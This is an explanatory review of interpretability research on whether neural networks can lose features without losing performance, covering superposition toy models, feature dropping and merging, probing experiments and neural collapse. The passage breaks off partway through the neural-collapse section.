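# Whether neural networks can lose features without losing performance, and whether features encode concepts

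## What a feature is, and what it means to lose one

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing it through a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the numbers it receives. Engineers choose the layers and the training procedure. Training then sets the weights, the numbers that govern the arithmetic, without anyone specifying what each weight is for. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out what a network has learned. They commonly describe a network as a collection of features, each standing for something a person could name, such as a dog's head, the colour red or a particular bridge.

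Deleting a feature from a network often hardly changes its overall score, although the description above suggests that the network should get worse at its job. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place, and found a unit that responded to beds. When they deleted it, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

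### Activations, directions, features and concepts

For each input, every layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called its activations. A layer with 500 units produces 500 numbers, so its activations mark a point in a space of 500 dimensions. Each unit (or neuron), such as AlexNet's bed unit, is one axis of its layer's space. A direction is any fixed mixture of units, for example unit 3 plus half of unit 40. Multiplying each activation by its unit's weight in the mixture and adding up the results measures how far the activations extend along that direction.

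A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, and researchers usually assume that it corresponds to a direction in the network's activation space. A concept is a category or property that a person can name and apply, such as "dog" or "past tense". Under these definitions, a feature does not have to match a concept.

Published papers use "feature" more loosely. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that the word sometimes means a part of the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. Philosophers call the part the vehicle of a representation and the property its content. Deleting a unit destroys a vehicle, but the network loses the content only if it doesn't carry that content anywhere else.

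Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study that much later work builds on, considered three working definitions of a feature:

- Any function of the input. They thought this too broad, since "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two, and the definition admits all of them.
- An interpretable property, meaning the presence in the input of a concept that humans understand. Their worry here was AlphaFold, the system that predicts how proteins fold, which might rely on some chemical structure that people do not yet understand.
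- A property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Curve detectors qualify, because they turn up again and again in capable vision models.

"Toy Models of Superposition" tentatively uses the large-network definition, which it acknowledges is slightly circular. It does not adopt the definition by interpretable properties, the only one that mentions human understanding.

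Researchers still disagree about what a feature is. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as units of representation that cannot be split into simpler independent factors, whether or not they match human concepts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a subspace of the (possibly transformed) activations, whose meaning has to be established by experiment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, although its definition of "concept" allows for units of information that no human vocabulary describes. So "features encode concepts" is true by definition in some papers, while in others it is an empirical claim that experiments could refute.

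### How researchers look for features

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions. If it is right, the activations h for an input x are roughly a weighted sum,

h(x) ≈ a₁(x)·w₁ + a₂(x)·w₂ + …

where each w is a direction and each a(x) is the strength of the corresponding property in that input. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which language models represent words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result is close to "queen". Barez and colleagues separate a strong version, on which directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak one that claims this for some concepts only. They find good support for the weak version and a growing list of counterexamples to the strong one, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces. For such a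 feature, deleting one direction is at best a partial deletion.

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 500 dimensions can hold at most 500 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles, and Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use this extra room. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of every other feature whose direction overlaps with it, which is called interference. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, that is, absent from most inputs. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features stored on a single axis with opposite signs, so that h = f₁ − f₂. A positive number means that the first is present and a negative number the second. The scheme fails only when both are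 present, because they cancel and the reading is zero. If each independently occurs in 1% of inputs, both occur together in one input in 10,000. Superposition would explain why many neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, and it means that deleting one neuron can remove parts of several features. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, since neurons can come to respond to several things for other reasons.

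A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a named property from a network's activations. For example, *Representation in large language models* (2025) suggests testing whether the first layer of an English–French translation model carries information about the input's language by training a probe on that layer's activations for inputs whose language is known. If the information is missing, the probe's error stays high. A good score may not show that the network carries the information, because a probe can learn a task by itself. In 2019 experiments, Hewitt and Liang gave every word type a random label, and probes often did well on these meaningless labels too, as *Amnesic Probing* (2020) recounts. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low linear-probe score need not mean that the feature is absent. In the one-axis example above, the best linear probe never recovers more than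 half of the variance of either feature, however rare the two become, while a decoder with a simple non-linear step recovers nearly all of it.

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for features without listing properties in advance. An SAE is an auxiliary network with two layers. Its encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, and its decoder approximates the activations from that list as a weighted sum of learned directions. Training penalises reconstruction error and the total size of the numbers in the list, so nearly all of them are zero for any one input. Each entry in the list is a latent, and researchers label it by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents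 were active on any token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The largest SAE had about 34 million latents, about 65% of which never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. A latent is therefore an estimate of a feature, and it can change when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random start.

### Why losing features ought to hurt

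The expectation that opened this discussion, that a network should perform worse if it loses features, assumes that features encode concepts and that tasks need concepts. It is hard to see, for example, how anything could sort dogs by breed without registering ears and muzzles.

People hold this view because the examples are persuasive. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers have found neurons in vision models that respond to curves, to cars and to dog heads in a particular orientation. They add that a floppy-ear detector might be among the most important features for ImageNet, a large image collection in which telling dog breeds apart is a central task. In language models, the most familiar example is the latent that Templeton and colleagues found for the Golden Gate Bridge. It fires on both descriptions and images of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE on text alone. They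 set two tests for such a label. The concept should be reliably present when the latent is active, and forcing the latent up or down should change the model's output in a fitting way. They checked the first by having another model rate the activating text on a scale from 0 to 3. Latents that pass both tests look much like concepts that the model uses.

The inference depends on three assumptions besides its two premises. The first is that the network holds the concept only in the deleted direction. Barez and colleagues use the example of refusal, a chatbot's tendency to decline harmful requests. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing, but other structures in the same model may also represent refusal. When information is redundant in this way, losing one copy has little effect. The second assumption is that the feature's label is right. *When the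 Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) warns that being able to describe a feature does not establish what the feature does in the computation. The third is that the measure of performance would show the damage. If a score stays level after a deletion, any of these assumptions may have failed, and it is disputed how far the result counts against the premise that features encode concepts.

### Dropping, merging and removal

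Networks can lose features in ways that have little in common except the word.

Dropping happens during training, when the network gives a feature no representation at all. A small classifier trained on few pictures of parrots may never form anything that responds to parrots. Elhage and colleagues saw this in very small networks, where the direction for a dropped feature has a length of about zero.

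Merging, which also happens during training, gives two or more features a single representation, so the difference between them is lost. Fur and ears tend to appear together in photographs of animals, so a network with limited capacity might represent both with a single direction. If their values are a and b, the network keeps the sum a + b and discards the difference a − b. Features in superposition also share space, but a later layer can usually recover each value separately. It cannot do so after a merger because the activations no longer contain the difference.

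Experimenters remove, or ablate, a feature after the network has been trained. Zhou and colleagues set the bed unit's weights and bias to zero, so it contributed nothing for any image. Others subtract a direction from the activations or switch off an SAE latent.

These losses need different evidence. Removal is easy to measure because an experimenter can compare the network before and after, although it may take away more than intended if directions overlap. When a network drops or merges features, there is no earlier version to compare it with. To show that a network dropped a feature, a researcher has to know which features the data offered, and nobody has a full list for ordinary photographs or text. A network that dropped a feature had all of training to adjust its other weights to the gap, while one that loses a feature to an experimenter still has later layers whose weights fit the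 missing input. Even if a network can perform well without learning a feature, removing that feature from a trained network may therefore hurt performance.

### Encoded, used and needed

"The network has a dog feature" can mean several things. A property is encoded if someone can read it from the activations. It is used if changing it changes the output. It is needed if losing it lowers performance.

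Encoding is the easiest to show and the least informative. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found mainly that networks can encode linguistic properties incidentally, even when the task does not require them. Joshi and colleagues explain why no probe can show that a network uses what it encodes. Suppose the activations at one layer predict very accurately whether a chatbot will refuse a request. The layer might cause the refusal, or an earlier layer might encode a different concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. Telling these apart requires an intervention. Some definitions of a feature therefore include a causal condition, such as that of Barez and colleagues, who require a feature to be causally relevant to the expression of its concept and so exclude properties that are merely encoded.

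A network can also use a property without needing it. Changing the property may alter the network's outputs, perhaps by making the network less confident, but leave enough answers correct to maintain the score. A redundant copy of the property may also compensate for the change.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a finer scale of six levels. The scale uses R² to measure how well a decoder recovers a feature. R² is the share of the variance in the feature's value that the decoder accounts for, so 1 is perfect recovery and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

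| Level | What the claim asserts | Closest plain sense |
|---|---|---|
| L1, representation | Some decoder predicts the feature from the activations better than a predictor that ignores them | Encoded, weakly |
| L2, accessibility | A decoder of a stated type recovers the feature with R² above a chosen threshold | Encoded, to a known accuracy |
| L3, identification | A method finds the feature's own direction, apart from its sign, scale and order in the list | None: it concerns where the feature is |
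| L4, functional substitution | Replacing the activations with their reconstruction leaves the network's behaviour intact | Bears on needed: the behaviour survives without whatever the reconstruction omits |
| L5, causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Used |
| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | An account in terms of features predicts the results of changes to which nobody fitted it | Used, with an explanation of how |

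The levels match the plain senses only approximately, and meeting one level does not guarantee meeting those below it. A decoder can read a feature's value accurately (L2) even when the data do not determine which directions the network itself uses (L3). A reconstruction can preserve behaviour (L4) through a different computation from the original, and so fail at L6. No level corresponds exactly to "needed", because L5 tests whether behaviour changes, and behaviour can change without the score getting worse. AlexNet's bed unit would pass a test of use however "use" is defined, but whether the network needed it depends on which score is used.

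### Performance is nearly always an average

Performance is a score on a stated measure, which for a classifier is usually accuracy on a test set. Zhou and colleagues point out that when every class has the same number of test images, the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the drops in each class. This explains the bed result. Their test set had 200 images for each of 365 places, so a fall of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 23/365, or about 0.06 of a point. If the network had gone from recognising every youth hostel to recognising none, overall accuracy would have dropped by only 0.27 of a point.

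This problem is worse in language models. Their performance is usually measured by loss, the average error in predicting the next token, or by perplexity, the exponential of that average. Lower is better for both. Suppose a feature matters for one token in 10,000, and deleting it raises the loss on those tokens by one unit, which makes the correct token nearly three times less probable. The average loss rises by only 0.0001 and perplexity by about 0.01%. Tests of single interventions also tend to use averages. According to Joshi and colleagues, they typically measure the average change in token probabilities over a set of prompts. That average depends heavily on which prompts the experimenter chose.

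Gains can also offset losses in an average score. When Zhou and colleagues deleted single units, the network did slightly better on a few classes, and they could find no meaningful connection between those classes and the deleted unit. If the average is unchanged after a deletion, the network may have lost nothing, the damage may have affected only a small share of the inputs, or improvements elsewhere may have offset it. Distinguishing these cases requires breaking the score down by class or type of input.

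## When theory says a feature can be dropped or merged

There is no full list of features for real text or photographs, so theorists invent the data. They decide what the features are, how often each occurs and how much each matters, then train a very small network and look at which features it kept. Because they know everything about the data, they can also calculate how much losing each feature should reduce performance.

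### The toy model

Most of this work uses a model that Elhage and colleagues built. An input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list through a layer with only m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with one column per feature, and that column is the feature's direction in the layer. Multiplying by Wᵀ reads the activations h back along the same directions. The bias b adds a fixed number to each output, and the ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

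L = average over inputs of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, a number that the experimenter chooses.

Without the ReLU, the best such network keeps the m most important features at right angles to one another and drops the rest, however sparse they are. Elhage and colleagues explain that representing another feature lowers the loss, but interference raises it. In a purely linear network, the interference always outweighs the benefit once the dimensions are full. The ReLU reduces interference by removing the negative part, and a slightly negative bias lets it remove small positive interference too.

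In one run, a network had 5 dimensions to represent 20 features, each 30% less important than the one before. When the features were dense (active on every input), the network kept five and dropped fifteen. As the features became sparser, the network represented more of them. The less important features began to share dimensions first, and the most important did so last.

### Three outcomes and a sharp boundary

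After training, a feature's column has a length of about 1 if the network represents the feature and about 0 if it doesn't. The network may fail to learn a feature, represent it in dimensions shared with other features, or give it a dimension of its own.

To find the boundaries between these states, Elhage and colleagues studied the smallest interesting case, two features and one dimension. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the share of inputs on which the features were active from 100% down to 1%. At each setting they trained ten networks and discarded the worst. As the second feature's importance rose, it switched abruptly from one state to another rather than fading in gradually.

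*Toy Models of Superposition* compares its training results with three arrangements whose loss can be calculated exactly: keeping only the first feature, keeping only the second, or storing both with opposite signs. Each arrangement has its own loss curve, and the best choice changes where two curves cross. The paper calls this abrupt change in features a phase change. The loss doesn't jump at the crossing, because a network that represents the second feature and one that has dropped it have exactly the same loss there.

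### Dropping against sharing

The comparison is simple to do by hand if each feature is either on (1) or off (0). Suppose each of the two is on with probability p, independently of the other. The first has importance 1 and the second has importance I.

If the network gives its one dimension to the first feature, it always reconstructs that feature correctly. It outputs zero for the second and is wrong by 1 whenever the second is on. The average cost of dropping is

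I × p.

If it stores the two with opposite signs, as in the earlier one-axis example, it goes wrong only when both are on, and the error is then 1 for the first feature plus I for the second. Both are on with probability p², so the average cost of sharing is

(1 + I) × p².

Dropping the second feature gives a lower loss when Ip < (1 + I)p², or I < p/(1 − p). At p = 0.1 the threshold is 0.11, so the network should drop the second feature only if it matters less than about a ninth as much as the first. By the same reasoning, it should drop the first feature instead if I is above (1 − p)/p, which is 9 at p = 0.1.

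| Each feature is on in | Drop the second if I is | Share if I is | Drop the first if I is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of inputs | below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1.5 | above 1.5 |
| 10% of inputs | below 0.11 | 0.11 to 9 | above 9 |
| 1% of inputs | below 0.01 | 0.01 to 99 | above 99 |

When features are sparse, sharing is best over a wide range. That range closes at p = ½, which agrees with the equal-importance case that Shi and colleagues work through.

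These losses assume that the network outputs zero for a dropped feature. The network can do better by using its bias to always output the feature's average value, p. The loss from dropping the feature then falls from Ip to Ip(1 − p), and the threshold rises to p/(1 − 2p), or 0.125 at p = 0.1. The output is right on average, but it is the same whether the feature is on or off.

In this two-feature case, whether to drop a feature depends on its importance and on how often the other feature is on, but not on its own rarity. If the features have different frequencies p₁ and p₂, dropping the second gives a loss of Ip₂ and sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)p₁p₂. The p₂ cancels, so dropping is better when I is below p₁/(1 − p₁). This threshold rises with p₁ because a more common first feature causes more collisions.

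Rarity does matter when more features share the available dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features in two dimensions, with each feature active on 5% of inputs, and the feature directions formed a regular pentagon. When they made one feature rarer, the others moved closer to it. Past a certain point, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite directions, and the rare feature's column of weights shrank to zero.

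### Merging features that occur together

Storing two features with opposite signs works badly if they tend to occur together, since that is when they cancel. Take the extreme case. Two equally important features are always active on the same inputs, a fraction p of the total, but their values a and b are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. With one dimension, the network has three obvious options:

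- It can drop b. The squared error is b², which averages 1/3, so the cost is p/3.
- It can store them with opposite signs. The ReLU then returns the difference for the larger value and zero for the smaller, and the total error is twice the square of the smaller value. This also averages 1/3, so the cost is again p/3.
- It can keep only their sum and output (a + b)/2 for both. Each output is wrong by half the difference, so the total squared error is (a − b)²/2. The average of (a − b)² is 1/6, and the cost is p/12.

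Merging therefore adds a quarter as much loss as dropping. Supplying the dropped feature's average through the bias reduces the loss from dropping only to p/3 − p²/4, which is still more than the p/12 from merging unless the features are always on. This advantage depends on the toy model's simple decoder. Because the two features occur together, a more flexible decoder that kept only a could output b's average value of one half whenever a was present, which would also give a loss of p/12.

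Trained networks do merge features in this way. Elhage and colleagues report that when a network has room for only one of two correlated features, it represents their principal component, the single mixture that captures the most variation, which here is (a + b)/√2. They also trained networks on six features in three correlated pairs. When the features were very sparse, the network kept all six, arranged as a hexagon with partners side by side. As the features became less sparse, the pairs progressively collapsed into their principal components. These networks seem to place correlated features at right angles if they can, put them close together if they cannot, and merge them only when space runs out.

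Uncorrelated features can also merge. Shi and colleagues describe a calculation by Tom McGrath for a network with two features, one dimension and no bias. When both features are important and neither is sparse, the best weights can both be close to 1/√2, so the network outputs the average of the two features in place of each one.

Merging is harder to notice than dropping because it leaves a direction behind. If an image classifier merged fur, ears and eyes, the resulting direction would still respond to a recognizable concept, roughly "animal". A researcher who labelled it from the images that activate it would see no sign that three narrower concepts were missing. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, expect the features of real models to be correlated, so merging may be common outside toy models.

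### Sharing out a limited number of dimensions

A layer with thousands of features has to divide its dimensions among all of them at once. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat this as a budgeting problem. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where wᵢ is the feature's column in W and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features that share one dimension with equal and opposite columns have ½ each, and a dropped feature has 0. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions.

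The best allocation divides a fixed total capacity among features so that the loss is as low as possible. The marginal benefit of a feature is how much the loss would fall if that feature got slightly more capacity. If two partly represented features had different marginal benefits, moving capacity from the feature with the lower benefit to the one with the higher benefit would reduce the loss. So at the optimum, all partly represented features have the same marginal benefit, λ. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal benefit stays above λ until it fills that dimension, and it gets no capacity if its marginal benefit is below λ even at zero capacity.

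This argument assumes only that extra capacity never raises the loss and that the network can divide its capacity in any way. It implies that a network may drop a useful feature. Representing that feature would lower the loss, but using the same capacity for other features lowers the loss more.

Scherlis and colleagues solved the problem exactly for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ vᵢxᵢ², with fewer neurons than features. Here vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and they scale all features to the same variance. The answer depends on the features' kurtosis k, a statistic that is high when a variable is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A feature that is on with probability p, and is then uniform around zero, has k = 9/(5p), which is 18 at p = 0.1. If k is above 3, the optimal network

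- drops feature i if vᵢ is below 2λ/(k − 1),
- gives it a whole dimension if vᵢ is above λ, and
- makes it share if vᵢ lies in between.

The cut-off for dropping a feature is 0.12λ at p = 0.1 and 0.011λ at p = 0.01. If k is 3 or less, which for these features means they are on at least 60% of the time, sharing a dimension never helps, so the network gives each of the most important features its own dimension and drops the rest.

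The same three outcomes appear in a model with a different task and activation function, but the boundaries between them are not always as sharp. In the model of Scherlis and colleagues, sparse features move smoothly from no capacity to a full dimension as their importance rises, and only dense features jump. In the model of Elhage and colleagues, capacity stays close to ½ over a wide range because placing pairs of features in opposite directions works so well there. Shi and colleagues also caution that capacity is purely geometric and does not measure how accurately a feature can be read or whether later layers use it.

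### What the loss registers when features are rare

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained a version of the toy model with up to 10,240 features, all equally important but some much more frequent than others. They varied weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. With ordinary weight decay, the networks represented the most frequent features and dropped most of the others, which Liu and colleagues call weak superposition. When they reversed the setting so that it pushed columns towards a length of 1, the networks represented all the features with overlapping directions, which they call strong superposition. The data did not change, so whether a network drops a feature can depend on how engineers train the network as well as on how useful the feature is. At the same width, the networks with stronger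 superposition had lower loss.

Under weak superposition, nearly all the loss comes from dropped features, and it has a simple formula:

L = (4/3) × (sum of the frequencies of the dropped features)

The factor 4/3 is the average squared value of an active feature. The measured losses matched this formula closely.

The loss therefore depends only on the total frequency of the dropped features, not on how many there are. Dropping one feature that occurs once in 1,000 inputs raises the loss as much as dropping a hundred features that each occur once in 100,000. In one of the settings that Liu and colleagues used, a feature's frequency is proportional to 1/r^1.2, where r is its rank by frequency. If a network with 10,240 such features keeps the 1,000 most frequent and drops the rest, it loses 90% of the features but only about 10% of their occurrences. Its loss is about a tenth of what it would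 be if the network represented no features.

Averaging also hides large losses on rare tokens in language models, as the earlier example of one token in 10,000 showed. A feature might lower loss by 4 nats (the usual unit of loss) on only one token in 100,000, perhaps the surname of a minor historical figure. Dropping it would make the correct token about 55 times less probable there but raise average loss by only 0.00004 nats. Dropping a thousand such features, each helping with different tokens, would add only 0.04 nats in total. Training minimizes average loss, so it only very weakly favors using capacity to represent any one of them.

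Sharing can also make a network easier to mislead, which its average performance on ordinary test inputs would hardly reveal. Elhage and colleagues made small, deliberately harmful changes to the inputs of their toy networks, limiting each change to a tenth of the size of an average input. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these changes, since an attacker can disturb an important feature through every feature that overlaps with it. The researchers hesitate to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks has the same cause.

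Overlap also creates useless, accidental connections between features. Olah and colleagues trained two toy networks from different random starts, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful connections were strongly positive in both networks, but the accidental ones were unrelated between the two. Olah and colleagues describe these results as very preliminary.

### From partial to full representation

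A layer's width can determine whether it drops features at all. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) gave the toy model 10,000 features of equal importance and frequency, about 50 of which were active on each input. In narrow networks, some features had columns with almost no length, while the rest had columns of about equal length, a pattern the paper calls partial representation. Because the features were interchangeable, the split must come from chance events in training, such as the random starting weights. Two networks could therefore drop different features and have the same loss.

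As Guo and colleagues widened the layer, the fraction of features represented rose continuously until it reached 1 at a critical width. Beyond that width, the network represented every feature. The critical width grows roughly in proportion to

E × ln(n/E)

where E is the average number of active features per input and n is the total number of features. With E = 50 and n = 10,000 this comes to about 265, up to a constant factor that the theory does not fix precisely. Doubling the total number of features raises it only to about 300, while doubling the number active at once raises it to about 460. How crowded each input is therefore matters far more than how many features exist.

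Below the critical width, it is better for a network to drop some features than to add to the noise, even when each feature is active on only 0.5% of inputs. With 50 features active on every input, each represented feature picks up a little interference from all of them. The total interference shrinks as the layer gets wider, whereas the harm from dropping a feature does not depend on width. The p against p² calculation seems to rule out dropping features this sparse, but it leaves out this constant interference because it counts collisions between two features. Guo and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that a network should always represent more features than it has dimensions, since adding one more feature as the opposite of an existing one brings a benefit of order p and a harm of order p². Even when the networks dropped features, they represented more than one per dimension.

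Widening a network reduces the loss only slowly while the network is still dropping features. Once it represents them all, the loss begins to fall in inverse proportion to width. When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the networks represented the frequent ones first. So a narrow network tends to drop the features whose absence raises the average loss least.

It is harder to say whether real language models are wide enough to avoid dropping features. Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the model's output weights as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap between rows shrank roughly in inverse proportion to width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as width to the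 power −0.91, close to the −1 expected under strong superposition, where a network drops no features. They conclude that language models are in this regime.

That conclusion covers tokens, which are an easy case because the architecture reserves a row of weights for each one and the model has to be able to output any of them. The architecture reserves no weights for concepts such as a bridge, a legal doctrine or a minor historical figure, so a model could represent its whole vocabulary and still drop many of the concepts in its training text. Guo and colleagues mention some evidence of dropping from Sarkar and Deka (2026), who trained narrow models to imitate a larger language model. Below a critical width of the same form, the loss levelled off at a floor, which Guo and colleagues attribute to discarded features.

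### What the toy models assume

In all of these models, the experimenter supplies the features and decides how much they matter. A real network has to compute its features from pixels or text, and their importance depends on the task in ways nobody can specify in advance. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks. The theory can show that a network may do well, or even best, without some of the features in its data. But the toy features are entries in a list of random numbers and have no meaning, so the theory cannot show whether the features a network keeps correspond to concepts.

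Two of the simplifications probably make losing features look more harmful to performance than it is in practice. The toy network has to reproduce every feature, while a real classifier can drop any property that does not help predict its labels. In most of these experiments, the features are also independent, so a missing feature cannot be inferred from the others. In photographs and text, a network can often infer a missing property from those it still represents, as the flexible decoder did with b.

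Squared error may also shape the results. On the forum LessWrong, Linda and Phil argue that it gives a network no reason to prefer sharing to dropping or merging if the readout is linear and the features are on or off. Their point is easy to check with three features in two dimensions, exactly one of which is on at a time:

- If the network drops one feature, it makes an error of 1 whenever that feature is on, which is a third of the time. The average loss is 1/3.
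- If it merges two features, it outputs ½ for both when either is on. The squared errors add up to ½, and this happens two thirds of the time, so the average loss is again 1/3.
- If it spreads the three directions evenly, like the corners of an equilateral triangle, and scales the outputs as well as possible, the average loss is 1/3 once more.

When the three options tie, small influences such as the random starting weights can decide what happens to a feature. Linda and Phil trained small linear networks with squared error and found no consistent pattern in the resulting directions. Penalising the fourth power of the error instead spread the directions out, as did cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. With binary cross-entropy, which scores each feature separately as a yes-or-no prediction, networks with four or five features represented two of them and dropped the rest.

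The objection does not affect the calculations for the ReLU model, because with a ReLU on the output the triangle recovers all three features perfectly whenever only one is on, and the tie disappears. But the objection does show that the choice between dropping, merging and sharing depends on the loss function and the readout as well as on the features. Squared error limits the penalty for missing an on-or-off feature to 1, however confident the network was that the feature was absent. Under cross-entropy the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit, so dropping a rare feature could increase the loss more than it does in the toy models. Liu and colleagues argue that cross-entropy behaves much like squared error as long as the overlaps are small, but they also suggest that cross-entropy may be one reason language models end up in strong superposition. Linda and Phil call their proof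 incomplete, and their experiments used at most five features in two dimensions.

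## Experiments in which the features are known

The toy models cannot show what happens to a concept such as "red" or "dog". To study this, other researchers train more ordinary networks on images built from properties that people can name, or on photographs and words that people have already labelled. Because the researchers know which properties the data contain, they can check which ones the network still represents after training.

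### Features that the task does not need

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-50, to name one of these properties when the other two were unrelated to the label. They then trained linear probes to read all three properties from the upper layers, and did the same with untrained networks, whose weights were random.

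Before training, a probe could read colour perfectly from one of AlexNet's upper layers, and it could read shape and texture at better than chance. Training the network to name one of these properties raised the probe's accuracy for that property, unless it was already perfect, and lowered its accuracy for the other two, though both stayed above chance. A network trained on shape therefore suppresses colour without losing it entirely, and some of what a probe finds in a trained network was there before training.

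Hermann and Lampinen made two properties predict the label equally well, as if every triangle were red and every red object a triangle, so that either was enough for a perfect score. After training, probes always read one property much better than the other. They read colour better than shape, and shape better than texture, which was also the order in untrained networks. Sometimes the neglected property became harder to read than before training.

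Colour is directly present in an image, but a network has to compute some features by combining several parts of the input. To compare the two kinds of feature, Hermann and Lampinen switched to inputs made of 32 zeros and ones. A single layer could extract the easy feature, while the hard one required XOR ("one or the other but not both"). The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard one matched it 90% of the time. Probes could read the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless, but they could read the hard one reliably only when the network was using it. Non-linear probes did little better.

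So a network may never form a feature that is hard to compute if an easier one will do. In this experiment that lowered accuracy, since a network using only the hard feature could have been right 90% of the time. The trained network's score doesn't show this, because it doesn't measure how well a different network could have done.

### Equal accuracy, unequal representation

In those experiments the features competed to predict a single label. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) removed the competition by giving each feature its own output. In its simplest experiment, the easy feature is the value of one input, and the hard feature is whether the sum of four other inputs is odd. The two features are statistically independent, and the trained network gets both right on every test item.

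The measure of how strongly a layer represented a feature was the R² from predicting the layer's activations from the feature's value. The easy feature accounted for far more of the variance than the hard one. Features present in 10% of the training data also accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning, since it narrowed when Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first. A network can also compute a hard feature through many different intermediate steps. When they trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of the feature's four inputs, the gap vanished. ResNets that had to name the colour, texture and shape of a single object showed the opposite bias, representing shape most strongly although they learned it most slowly.

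A feature with low variance can still control the network's answers. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the network's typical activations when a feature was present and when it was absent. By adding or subtracting multiples of this difference, they could flip the network's answer about that feature on every test item without changing its answers about the other feature. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change in the activations.

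Simplifying a network's activations can hide a feature that the network uses. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, the network's accuracy on the easy feature was still perfect. Its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four components. They warn that SAEs may have the same weakness, because an SAE's reconstruction error depends mostly on high-variance features. An SAE's dictionary could therefore lack a feature that the network represents and needs.

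### Whether coarse labels merge finer classes

If a network learns from photographs labelled only "dog", it has no obvious reason to keep the breeds apart. Neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020, suggests that it will merge them. It appears when training continues after the network already classifies every training image correctly. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) defines it by three conditions on the last layer before the output:

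- Every image in a class produces the same activations, which are the average for that class.
- Measured from their common centre, the class averages all have the same length, and every pair is separated by the same angle.
- The final classifier's weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's average.

With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class averages is −1/(K − 1), so with five classes every pair is about 104 degrees apart. If the collapse were complete, the last layer would contain only the label. Poodles and beagles would share one point, and dogs would be no closer to cats than to trucks. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) takes this view, describing all other information about the class as suppressed and information useful for completing or generating images as severely lost.

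Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested this by withholding known labels from a network. They combined the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They then trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on the five coarse labels until it made no errors on the training images. The activations formed five tight clusters, as neural collapse predicts, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes.

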